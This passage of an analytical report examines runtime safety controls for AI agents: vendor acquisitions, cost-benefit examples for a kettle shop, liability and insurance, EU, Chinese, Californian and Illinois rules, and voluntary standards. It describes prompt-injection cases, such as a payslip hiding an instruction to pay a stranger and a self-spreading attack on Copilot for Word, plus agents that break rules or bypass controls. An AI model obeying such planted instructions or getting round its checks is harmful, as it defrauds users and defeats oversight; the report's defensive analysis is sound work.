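These deals may mean that runtime controls are becoming ordinary infrastructure. Customers want them in the products they already use, so the makers of those products buy the technology. Palo Alto Networks' AI security product, Prisma AIRS, had just over 100 customers in the company's second fiscal quarter of 2026, according to Eberly in *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2*. Two quarters later, the company reported over 800 customers and more than $100 million in annual recurring revenue, the yearly value of current subscriptions. It called AIRS its fastest-growing product ever.

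The other reading is that the function can't support independent companies. Forrester suggests that budget pressure on security departments helped persuade founders to sell early. It also says the acquirers mainly wanted to avoid being the only large vendor without an AI security story. If so, some of the acquisition prices reflect competition among vendors more than customer demand.

CrowdStrike's accounts lend some support to this. Of the $222.7 million it paid for Pangea, it assigned only $13.2 million to existing technology. Almost all the rest was goodwill, which it attributed mainly to Pangea's staff, planned growth in new markets and the benefits of combining the two companies. Pangea's goodwill share was 94%, but a high share is normal in such deals, and CrowdStrike recorded 87% to 92% in three others. The stronger evidence is that it recorded no separate value for Pangea's customer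 relationships, although it valued those of another acquisition, Adaptive Shield, at $7.5 million. CrowdStrike also reported that Pangea had no material effect on its results that year.

AIRS brings in about $100 million in recurring revenue. That is a lot for a product's first year, but it is only about 1.1% of the $9.1 billion in recurring revenue that Palo Alto Networks reports for its newer security products. The $100 million also overstates what customers spend on filters and policy checks alone, because AIRS combines several modules and covers more than runtime controls.

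The new funding rounds are evidence against the pessimistic reading because they show that investors expect a market. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since investors sometimes expect to make their money from a sale to a larger company. Fiddler had raised $100 million in total before CrowdStrike agreed to buy it for a reported $400 million, which would be a good result for its investors even if Fiddler never made a profit.

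Both readings could be right, because a control can come with almost every product and still not support a company that sells only that control. This may be fine for deployers, as long as suppliers keep improving the control once it no longer earns its own income. One example of the risk is runtime application self-protection, which never became common after larger companies absorbed it.

Renewal data would help separate the readings. Palo Alto Networks reports that customers who standardised on its platform now spend over 20% more than they did a year earlier, but this figure covers all of its products. A better test would be whether customers keep paying for AIRS when they could save money by dropping it from the contract. Usage data would also help. Customers who send most of their agents' actions through a control and let it block some of them depend on it, and a licence count doesn't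 show this.

A separate budget would be another good sign, because someone then has to defend the expense every year. Palo Alto Networks, for example, reported that a payments company signed a $53 million deal that included a high seven-figure sum for AIRS. This suggests that at least one large customer values the product in its own right, though companies choose their best deals for earnings calls. Elsewhere it may be unclear whose budget should cover the controls. An earlier edition of Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Ann Barron-DiCamillo, the head of information security at U.S. Bank, says her job has grown to include AI governance and that no single leader can own all of it.

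### How many organisations use these controls?

Customer counts are poor evidence of who pays for runtime safety controls. A product with 800 customers could be checking every action their agents take, or only logging the traffic of one pilot project at each company. Promptfoo says a quarter of Fortune 500 companies use its tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), but a company might count as a user because one developer installed the free version.

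Growth rates can mislead even more. CrowdStrike's management said adoption of its Pangea-based product rose fivefold in one quarter, according to Futurum Group's *CrowdStrike Q4 FY 2026 Earnings Extend ARR Scale and AI Security Focus*. SentinelOne's recurring revenue from Prompt Security more than doubled in a quarter, according to MarketBeat's summary of the company's results. Both increases are plausible for products that a much larger sales force had just started selling. But a fivefold rise could mean going from 10 customers to 50, or from 1,000 to 5,000.

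Surveys have a different problem, which is that respondents may understand "guardrails" differently. Almost any Foundry customer could truthfully answer that it uses guardrails in production, because Microsoft applies a filter by default. A company that enforces payment limits on every agent would give the same answer. A useful survey would ask organisations with agents in production what share of tool calls they check and whether their controls block calls or only log them. It would also publish the number and type of organisations that answered.

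If as few large companies have agents in production as Cisco's survey suggested, a survey of all large companies would mostly record plans to buy, which a vendor could easily present as adoption. Forecasts of the market's size call for the same caution, because their publishers often sell to the vendors in that market.

### When is a control worth its price?

A deployer can compare a year with the control to a year without it:

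net benefit = loss avoided − cost of false blocks − price and upkeep

The table applies this to two of the kettle shop's systems. All the figures are illustrative. In both systems, the filter catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones.

| | Product chatbot | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations or refund requests a year | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Harmful ones without the control | 20 | 100 |
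| Average loss from each | $50 | $600 |
| Loss avoided | $900 | $54,000 |
| Harmless ones blocked | 1,000 | 250 |
| Cost of each false block | $1 | $15 |
| Total cost of false blocks | $1,000 | $3,750 |
| Yearly price and upkeep | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Net benefit | −$5,100 | +$30,250 |

Even if the chatbot's filter were free, its false blocks would cost the shop $100 a year more than the mistakes it prevents. The refund control costs four times as much as the filter but saves the shop well over its price.

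That result depends heavily on the false block rate. If the control held 5% of honest refunds, as some model-based judges do in published tests, the false blocks would cost about $37,400 and the shop would lose about $3,400 a year overall. With these figures, the control breaks even at a false block rate of around 4.5%.

The shop should also compare the commercial product with the next cheapest option. Suppose the shop's own refund cap, which costs almost nothing, would prevent $48,000 of the $60,000 in fraud. Adding the product raises this to $54,000, so it prevents only $6,000 more and costs $23,750 in fees and false blocks. The shop should write the cap first, then decide whether the remaining fraud justifies buying anything.

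Averages work less well for rare disasters. Help Net Security reports that Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys advises starting from a few loss scenarios and working down to the assets behind them. In one scenario for the shop, an attacker might take over the refund agent and empty an account holding $2 million. At a 1% chance per year, the expected annual loss is $20,000, but a shop that couldn't survive losing $2 million might reasonably pay much more than $20,000 a year to prevent it.

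The calculation also includes only losses that the shop itself bears. Most of the harm from a chatbot's dangerous medical advice falls on the customer who receives it, and if a model helps someone build a weapon, the harm falls on strangers. A deployer that counts only its own losses will therefore buy too little protection against these harms, unless the law, its customers or the risk to its reputation gives it a financial reason to prevent them.

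### Who pays when a control fails?

The buyer of a control normally still bears the loss if the control fails. CrowdStrike typically promises that its cloud services will work in line with general industry standards and its own documentation, but not that they will stop every attack. Customers of Falcon Complete, a version that CrowdStrike's staff manage, also get a limited warranty that covers certain costs of a breach. CrowdStrike has insured itself against claims under that warranty and reports no material costs from it.

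CrowdStrike's costs from the July 2024 outage give some idea of what a supplier pays when its product causes damage. The company recorded related expenses, including legal and professional fees, of about $60 million in one fiscal year and $118 million in the next, after expected insurance payments. It also gave customers what it calls commitment packages and offered certain customers settlements, which were immaterial in total and fully covered by insurance. Some claims and investigations were still open at the end of January 2026, and the company couldn't estimate what they might cost.

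Responsibility is less clear for AI controls, because several companies may handle the same action. If the refund agent pays a fraudster, the shop could blame the model, the filter, the gateway or its own settings. A shop has less reason to buy protection if it expects its model provider to cover the loss. A control can also create evidence against its owner. If a monitor flagged the fraud and nobody looked at the alert for days, the record would help anyone who sued the shop. Some managers probably avoid monitoring for this reason, though it is a poor one.

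Insurance can reduce demand for controls. Suppose the shop has a policy that covers the part of any loss above $25,000. A new control would halve the 1% yearly chance of the $2 million theft, reducing the expected loss by $10,000 a year. The shop would save only $125 of that, because it would have paid only the first $25,000 of the loss itself, and the insurer would save the other $9,875. The shop has little reason to pay for the control unless the insurer lowers its premium or makes the control a condition of cover.

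Before insurers can offer discounts for runtime controls, they have to know which controls reduce losses, and they have only a few years of claims involving AI agents to learn from. A fault in a widely used gateway could also cause losses at hundreds of insured companies on the same day. Excluding AI losses altogether is simpler. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the deployer, so it may increase demand for controls more than a discount would.

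The policy pays nothing for the shop's ordinary refund fraud, because each of the 100 fraudulent claims is far below $25,000. The shop therefore keeps the full benefit of preventing them.

### Buying without knowing the quality

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed how a market can suffer when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers don't. Buyers won't pay extra for quality they can't confirm, so sellers of better goods struggle to cover their higher costs. Runtime controls could have a similar problem, since an independent company that spends heavily on reducing misses may lose sales to a worse filter that comes free with a suite.

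In a trial, buyers can measure a control's false alarms far more easily than how well it protects them. Suppose a shop runs two products in alert mode for a month and gets about 4,200 refund requests, eight of them fraudulent. A product that catches 90% of fraud would find about seven, and one that catches 80% would find six or seven, so the shop couldn't tell which was better. But a false alarm rate of 0.5% would produce about 21 false alarms, while a rate of 5% would produce about 210. Vendors therefore have a strong incentive to compete on false alarm rates, which buyers can compare.

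The shop can improve the trial by adding a few hundred attacks of its own, or by hiring a testing company to write them. But the testers increasingly work for companies that sell models or controls. OpenAI will own a tool that customers can use to test AI models, including OpenAI's, for weaknesses. CrowdStrike will own both Dreadnode, which looks for weaknesses in agents, and Falcon Guardian, which it sells to protect them. Owning both could get problems fixed faster, but it also gives CrowdStrike a reason to find weaknesses that Falcon Guardian covers and little incentive to publish attacks that get past it.

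Lock-in makes a mistaken choice more expensive. Suppose another product would save the shop $8,000 a year, but switching would cost $30,000 for rewriting the rules, reconnecting the tools and retraining staff. The shop would need almost four years to recover that cost, and agent software may have changed a lot by then. The current supplier could therefore raise its price by several thousand dollars a year without losing the shop as a customer. A buyer that expects this may delay the purchase, sign only a short contract or choose a supplier it already depends on.

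The last choice favours large suites, whose owners are still growing. In November 2026, CrowdStrike announced plans to buy the cloud security company Zscaler for about $43.9 billion, and Infosecurity Magazine expects the deal to help CrowdStrike sell Falcon to Zscaler's roughly 8,000 customers. Those customers may get AI controls sooner and with less work. But they would find it harder to replace a poor AI control on its own, because it would share a contract, a dashboard and logs with their other security tools. Forrester advises buyers to ask whether AI security will come bundled or as a separate purchase. It is worth asking for a separate price even when the bundle is cheaper, because without one a customer can't easily tell what it would save by switching.

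## What do laws, standards and auditors require?

Laws can make companies protect people whose losses would never appear in the companies' accounts. Most AI laws so far require companies to manage risks, keep records and let people intervene, but let the companies choose what software to use.

Laws, standards and auditors set four kinds of requirements. An outcome requirement sets a result, such as resistance to manipulation. A process requirement specifies work people must do, such as reviewing risks every year. A records requirement covers what a company must log, keep or publish. A mechanism requirement specifies what the software must do while it runs. For the kettle shop, "pay no fraudulent refunds" would be an outcome requirement, "review refund fraud every quarter" a process requirement, "keep a log of refunds" a records requirement, and "hold any refund above 100 dollars until a person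 approves it" a mechanism requirement.

If a requirement specifies an outcome, a company can sometimes comply without any runtime control, for instance by removing its agent's access to a dangerous tool. The company has much less freedom to do this if the requirement specifies a mechanism.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk duties

The strictest duties in the European Union's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Some are standalone systems for purposes listed in the Act, such as screening job applicants or scoring people's credit. Others are part of products that already fall under safety law, such as medical devices.

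An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed these duties, including those in the four articles below. It entered into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the start date for standalone systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation. For AI inside regulated products, the duties now start on August 2, 2028.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" that help people identify risks and monitor the system. The Act lists minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. Those systems must record when each use began and ended, which database they searched, which input produced a match and who verified it. The list doesn't cover a credit agent, so its developer has to decide whether prompts,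 tool calls and blocked actions are relevant enough to log.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that records of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many serious failures come from confusion over who was supposed to check what. For example, an investigator might learn from a log that a loan officer clicked "approve" at 3:02, but not whether the officer had seen the applicant's income.

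Article 14 requires human oversight and comes closest of the four to naming a mechanism. The people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it "to a halt in a safe state", according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. The safe state matters for agents because a halt can leave a task half done, as when a bank's agent stops after taking money from one account but before adding it to another. The Act qualifies all of these abilities with "as appropriate and proportionate", so a developer has some room to argue about what each one involves.

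A stop button also depends on someone noticing a problem. If an agent makes 20 payments a minute and a member of staff spots the error after 15 minutes, 300 payments will already have gone out, even if the button works perfectly.

A recital in the Act's introductory text goes further than Article 14. It recommends, where appropriate, "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself", as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This fairly describes a policy engine outside the agent. However, a recital helps courts interpret the Act and creates no duty of its own.

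Article 15 sets an outcome for high-risk systems, which must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The security company SOCRadar quotes the requirement to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's "use, outputs or performance", and the duty to take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" certain attacks. These attacks include adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes. Hidden instructions in an email seem to fit that description, though the Act doesn't mention prompt injection by name. An input filter could therefore help a company comply, and so could a design like CaMeL, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans.

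Robustness also covers unintended problems. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) discusses distribution shift, in which a system's inputs come to differ from those its developers prepared it for. A credit agent tested on salaried workers may make more mistakes when many applicants are self-employed. A filter for attacks would not detect this, but a monitor that compares approval and default rates over time might.

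Article 26 requires deployers to monitor a high-risk system "on the basis of the instructions for use", so poor instructions weaken the monitoring. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must also keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the European Commission's *Article 26*.

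Under the Act, a provider is anyone who develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under their own name. A bank that builds a loan agent on a rented model is therefore both the provider and the deployer of that agent, and has both sets of duties.

Providers must also keep monitoring their systems after release. The Omnibus kept this duty but dropped a plan for a compulsory template. The Commission must instead publish guidance that includes a template by September 2, 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. That deadline is three months before the duties of developers of standalone systems begin.

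### What already applies to general-purpose models

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind most chatbots, have applied since August 2, 2025. The article on fines for their providers has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, explains that the Commission can evaluate these models and demand corrective measures.

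The EU AI Act requires all providers of general-purpose AI models to document them and give technical information to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models must also test them against attacks, reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These requirements mostly concern processes and outcomes.

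The Commission's code of practice, which providers can sign to help show that they comply, addresses runtime controls more directly. Its 2025 safety chapter lists examples of suitable safeguards, including monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse requests, and restricting who can use it. A provider that signs the code can choose a different combination if it can justify the choice.

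### China's filters and California's crisis referrals

China's rules are much more explicit about filters. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, remove it and correct the model. If users break the law using the service, the provider must act against them and keep records.

China's detailed requirements are in technical standards. Under TC260-003, a 2024 document from the country's cybersecurity standards committee, providers should check users' input with methods such as keywords and classifiers. The document requires a library of at least 10,000 keywords. If someone enters prohibited material three times in a row, or five times in a day, the provider should take steps such as suspending the service. A recommended national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has covered the same subject since November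 2025. Although these standards aren't statutes, regulators use them to assess services before allowing them to operate.

TC260-003 also sets limits on both kinds of error. A service must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones. Few other AI rules limit false refusals. However, the score depends on who decides which questions belong in each sample. In China the prohibited material includes political content, so accurately blocking criticism of the government helps a service pass.

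China's earlier rules focused mainly on content safety and gave little guidance on agents or emotional chatbots, according to *China's new AI rules* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Newer measures on human-like AI services took effect on July 15, 2026. Five government bodies issued them jointly, according to Latham & Watkins. Digital Policy Alert's summary, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence*, reports that Article 13 requires providers to identify risks to users promptly and take emergency measures, and that Article 19 requires a convenient way for users to leave. Providers can't meet the first requirement without some form of monitoring, but the summary doesn't specify a method, whereas the second requirement is itself a simple mechanism.

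California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, also covers companion chatbots but is much narrower and more specific. Operators must have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notification that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to "crisis service providers, including a suicide hotline or crisis text line" (LegiScan, *CA SB243*). The software has to detect these statements to send the notification at the right time, so the law requires detection and response while the product is in use. Operators can choose whether to use keywords, a classifier or a model-based judge for detection.

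If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must also show a notice at least every three hours in a continuing conversation, which requires only a timer. The notice tells the user to take a break and that the chatbot isn't human.

From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2026). People harmed by a violation can sue, which makes the law easier to enforce than one that relies on a regulator with few staff. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims' *California Companion Chatbot Bill* warns that the law may cover some chatbots whose purpose isn't purely social.

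### Do outside audits reach runtime controls?

An auditor can check a runtime control only if it is within the scope of the audit, and three recent measures on outside review differ a good deal on that scope.

Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers of the most capable models to commission an independent audit every year, starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The audit covers "compliance with the Act's obligations" and the internal controls behind that compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also sets rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that neither California's nor New York's law on such developers requires an independent audit.

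SB 315 mainly requires a developer to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, such as mass casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage. If the developer commits in its framework to running a classifier for questions about biological weapons, an auditor would have good reason to check that the classifier is running, but if it commits only to tests before release, the auditor may have no reason to look at runtime controls. The developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. A company that found its classifier too expensive could remove the commitment instead of failing the audit, though it would have to explain the change publicly.

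MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* notes that the Illinois law doesn't cover businesses that use these models. The kettle shop could run its refund agent without any checks and would not be audited under SB 315.

California's AB 1405 was introduced in 2025, and its text from that year provides for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by those on it. This could help a buyer avoid an auditor with a bad record, but the bill doesn't require any company to commission an audit and doesn't set a test for runtime controls.

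The White House Accord on Super Intelligence addresses deployment most directly. Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on September 29, 2026. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment "during training and deployment" and to ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee are each meant to check or oversee this work.

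The accord covers runtime controls because it includes monitoring during deployment. But Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that it creates no regulatory requirements. It also has no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. One company's auditor might spend a month attacking the monitor while another's only reads the manual, and both companies could say they had passed.

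After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that the signatories had agreed to hire an external auditor and form an internal team by December 31, 2026, and to set minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027 (CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, 2026). Those standards will show much more clearly than the accord what the companies think they promised. For instance, an auditor could test whether a company meets a standard that requires an alert within an hour when a model contacts an unapproved system.

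### What the voluntary standards recommend

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Most of the framework describes process, but it also recommends that organisations monitor how AI systems behave in production and have a way to override or deactivate any that don't behave as intended. It doesn't set thresholds or response times.

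NIST's newer work is more specific. In August 2025 it proposed "control overlays" for AI, which adapt its general catalogue of security controls to particular uses, including single agents and groups of agents. In early 2026, its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on agent standards. The overlays could matter more than the framework, because US federal agencies already have to select controls from the catalogue and auditors know how to check them.

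NIST's catalogue has long included controls that would suit agents, including a reference monitor, with almost the same three conditions that Anderson set in 1972, and the filtering of a program's output. Neither is in NIST's baselines, so an agency has to choose them. An overlay could change this with little effort by recommending both for agents with access to money or personal data.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI systems. Its annex lists 38 controls, including monitoring systems in operation and keeping event logs, which should be recorded at least while the system is in use. The organisation decides which controls apply and justifies leaving out the others. An outside body can then certify the management system. A certificate is decent evidence that someone is responsible for the logs, but a customer can't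 learn from it how many attacks a filter misses.

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes the most practical advice, which covers specific mechanisms but is voluntary. Its 2025 list of ten major risks for applications built on language models includes prompt injection and "excessive agency", or giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its job needs. For these risks, OWASP recommends filters on input and output, narrow permissions, and human approval for high-impact actions. It also recommends that the system receiving a request check the permission itself instead of relying on the model to decide. A second list, published in December 2025, covers risks for agents, including tool misuse, poisoned memory and failures that spread from one agent to another.

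All of these documents are voluntary unless a law or contract adopts them. A bank can, for example, refuse to buy from suppliers without an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A Texas law in force since January 2026 encourages companies to follow such documents without requiring it. A company that discovers its own violation through an internal review can have a defence if it substantially follows NIST's profile for generative AI or a similar framework.

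### One bank agent under each regime

Suppose a bank uses a rented model to run an agent that answers customers' questions, blocks lost cards, makes payments and decides applications for small loans. A customer uploads a payslip containing a hidden instruction to approve a loan of 5,000 euros and send the money to a stranger's account.

The table assumes that the agent serves customers in the place concerned.

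| Regime | Logs | Stop function | Checks on the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, loan decisions, from December 2, 2027 | Automatic event logs, kept with the bank's financial-services records | Staff can halt the agent safely and reverse its decisions | Resistance to errors and attacks, by a method the bank chooses |
| EU AI Act, payments and card blocking | None under the high-risk rules | None under the high-risk rules | Customers must know that they are dealing with AI |
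| China, generative AI measures and technical standards | Records of users' violations | Stop producing illegal content and suspend repeat offenders | Keywords, classifiers or similar checks on input |
| China, human-like services | Probably none | Probably none | Probably none |
| California, SB 243 | None if the agent only does customer service | None in that case | None in that case |
| Illinois, SB 315, and the White House Accord | None for the bank | None for the bank | None for the bank, but outside review of qualifying model developers |
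| NIST, ISO and OWASP (voluntary) | Event logs while the agent is in use | A way to deactivate the agent | Filters, narrow permissions and approval for high-impact actions |

The EU AI Act classifies the loan decision as high-risk because it evaluates a person's creditworthiness, but it doesn't list ordinary payments as high-risk. The bank would probably log and restrict both in the same way, since one agent handles them in one conversation. If a bank complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law, the Act treats its monitoring duty as fulfilled. This exemption covers only monitoring, so the bank should still expect to suspend an agent that it has reason to consider dangerous.

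Whether the entries for companion chatbots apply depends on how the bank uses the agent. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service. The compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions reports a similar exclusion in China's final measures, which it says cover services that provide sustained emotional interaction. If the bank gave its agent a personality and encouraged lonely customers to chat with it regularly, it could lose both exclusions.

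None of the binding AI rules in the table specifically requires the bank to send loan money only to an account the borrower has already verified, though that check would most reliably stop the stranger's payment. The bank might add the check to satisfy Article 15, or it might buy a better injection filter and rely on that instead.

Older banking law offers more protection here. EU payment rules generally require strong customer authentication, with at least two separate proofs of identity, when someone starts an electronic payment. For remote payments, the approval code must also be tied to the amount and the recipient. If hidden text changes the recipient after the customer has approved the payment, the code no longer matches and the payment fails. Exceptions include some small payments and recipients on the customer's trusted list. The rule also doesn't cover money that the bank itself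 sends, so it may not help with the first transfer of the loan. But it is a runtime control, and it works whether a person or an agent prepared the payment.

### Should a law name the mechanism?

The best argument for rules that name a mechanism is that someone can check for it before anything goes wrong. An outcome rule such as "prevent serious harm" is hard to enforce when the harm is rare, because a careless company can go for years without an incident and look as safe as a careful one. But anyone can type a sentence to a companion chatbot and see whether it displays a crisis hotline. Naming a mechanism also helps security managers who need a budget, because a control the law requires is much easier to justify than one that might prevent an incident.

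There is some evidence that requiring strong customer authentication reduces fraud. In August 2024, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank reported that card fraud was about ten times as common when the other party was outside the European Economic Area, where the rule may not apply. This isn't a controlled comparison, because foreign purchases differ from domestic ones in other ways too. Criminals have also adapted by persuading people to approve fraudulent payments themselves. But the gap is large enough that the rule very likely contributes to it.

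One argument against requiring specific controls by law is that the technology changes faster than the law does. A library of 10,000 keywords is easy to inspect, but model-based judges already handle context far better. The EU postponed its duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and by then agents had spread into uses that few people were discussing when the Act was drafted. A company that has to maintain an outdated filter also has less money for something better, which is a real cost for a small firm with two engineers.

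A law that names a mechanism can also reward the wrong number. In an invented example, two companion chatbots each have a million conversations, 1,000 of which include suicidal thoughts. The first operator's filter catches 95% of those conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, producing 950 correct referrals and 19,980 mistaken ones. The second catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.1%, producing 500 correct referrals and 999 mistaken ones. In their annual reports to California, the first operator would list 20,930 referrals and the second 1,499. The first count is about 14 times the second, but the first filter reached only 1.9 times as many people at risk. The first operator still made the better choice, because an unneeded hotline notice does little harm, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two reports.

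Companies can also treat rules on process and records as box-ticking. These rules may be easier to satisfy on paper than rules that require mechanisms, because they call for documents. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* describes companies that treat an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. IAPP would instead ask for a named reviewer, a trigger for intervention and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. *Article 15*, from the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists yes-or-no evidence of compliance, including whether a company has completed and recorded its robustness tests. A company could answer "yes" even if its system failed every test.

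It is better for regulators to require a specific mechanism when software can carry it out exactly and the need for it is unlikely to change. A safe way to stop an agent, a log of its actions and a fixed limit on payments all meet both conditions. Filters that judge meaning do not, so for those it is better to set a maximum error rate on a changing set of tests than to require a particular design. China's technical document combines this kind of test with a keyword list. The test is the part worth copying, provided that someone independent chooses the questions.

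An audit of the exact mechanisms could then be short and fairly cheap. The auditor would run a copy of the bank's agent with test accounts, ask it to make a forbidden payment by every route the bank has given it, press the stop button halfway through a transfer, and compare the log with the account records.

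## Should runtime safety controls be treated as core infrastructure?

Treating runtime safety controls as core infrastructure means running them the way companies run login systems and backups. Every AI system gets the controls by default. The controls run separately from the application, so a fault in the application can't disable them. One team or supplier maintains them as a shared service. They are hard to switch off, even for developers under deadline pressure.

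The case for treating runtime safety controls as core infrastructure is convincing for exact rules on actions that can't be undone, but much less so for filters that judge the meaning of text. Hardly anyone disputes the weaker claim that some controls are useful. A shop, for example, can get real protection from a refund cap written into its own code without treating safety controls as core infrastructure.

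In *AI Runtime Infrastructure*, Cruz (2026) comes close to the full proposal, arguing for a separate layer between the model and the application that follows an agent's work and can intervene at any step. The layer would work with any model and application, and contain no business rules. The paper's one complete example manages an agent's memory and doesn't enforce safety rules, so it offers little evidence about safety.

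### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

The main argument for the proposal has three premises: nobody can guarantee that a model will follow a rule, separate software can enforce the rule whatever the model does, and every relevant action passes through that software.

Strong evidence shows that models break rules. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), Hong, She and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University, who have no product to sell, studied agents for customer service, in-car assistance and medical records. In 20% to 78% of tasks, agents that received the requirements only as written instructions broke requirements that software could have enforced.

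Separate software can enforce many, but not all, of these requirements. Hong and colleagues judged that ordinary code could enforce 93 of 126 (74%), including 42 of 51 for customer service and 17 of 18 for the car, but only 34 of 57 for medical records. A language model wrote the medical requirements, so a real hospital's list might give a different result. The requirements that code could not enforce concern matters such as tone, invented facts and common sense. Checking those usually takes another model, so the protection again depends on a model working correctly.

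The weakest premise is that every action passes through the control, since guardscope found that most designs check only a few of the routes an agent can take. A company that installs a separate layer therefore still has to block the routes that bypass it.

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that defences against misuse must sit mainly outside models because models lack context. For example, a phishing email can read like any other email because the harmful part is the page it links to. A filter next to the model also lacks this context. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer defences where the attack arrives, such as the recipient's email scanner, which can check the link. Their argument supports controls outside the model, but not one shared layer around it.

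### Faster updates

Supporters also argue, often correctly, that a company can change a control faster than it can retrain a model. A shop can lower its refund cap in minutes. Anthropic trained a new classifier and brought Fable 5 back within three weeks of the June suspension, whereas the next version of the model came out two months later.

Speed helps only if someone can describe what to block. In July 2026, Willison, a software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", reported an attack on Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant. Instructions hidden in a source document could make the assistant alter a user's draft and copy the same instructions into it, so the draft could affect other documents. Microsoft had 144 days to work on a fix, but there was still no protection against the whole class of attack.

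A fast update can also spread a mistake quickly, as CrowdStrike's did, and the testing needed to prevent this uses up some of the time saved.

### One policy for many models

A company that uses four models would prefer to write its payment limit once. It can reuse an exact limit across all four, but the limit's effect on useful work varies by model. In the FORGE tests, the same airline rules helped one model a great deal and slightly hurt another.

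Sharing a policy between applications is harder. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found only five with checkable rules that apply across an agent's tasks. Each of the five tested agents with a narrow job, such as booking flights. A rule against cancelling a flight that has already departed is useless to an agent that updates medical records. Much of the protection comes from business rules like this one, which Cruz wants to keep out of the layer.

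In Hong and colleagues' study, 95% of the enforceable requirements needed only simple measures. Most were checks inside the tool, such as confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. The airline can put that check in its booking system, where it applies to every agent and human clerk. A shared service is more useful for logs, identities and approvals, which different applications can handle in much the same way.

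### Evidence for auditors

Outsiders currently have little evidence about the safety of deployed agents. He and Yu cite the 2025 AI Agent Index, which covered 30 of them. Only four came with agent-specific safety evaluations, and developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25. Controls that run separately from the agent can keep a record that doesn't rely on the agent's own reports.

*From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) proposes that every control have a named owner and that the evidence it produces be specified. Koch, an independent researcher, also points out that proving a control ran does not prove that the system is safe. A log may show that a check approved a payment without showing that the approval was right. An action that bypassed the check may leave no log entry, so an auditor also needs records from outside the control, such as a bank statement.

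The case for making a control hard to switch off is separate from these arguments and depends on how people behave under pressure. A developer who can disable a check in one line will be tempted to do so when it blocks a customer demonstration. Koch warns that people will bypass controls that make a system unusable. Requiring two people to approve disabling a control and to log their reason makes sense, but the control also has to be good enough that they rarely want to disable it.

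### False assurance

The most common objection is that a control can make people feel safer than they are. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, criticises products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security "95% is very much a failing grade". If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

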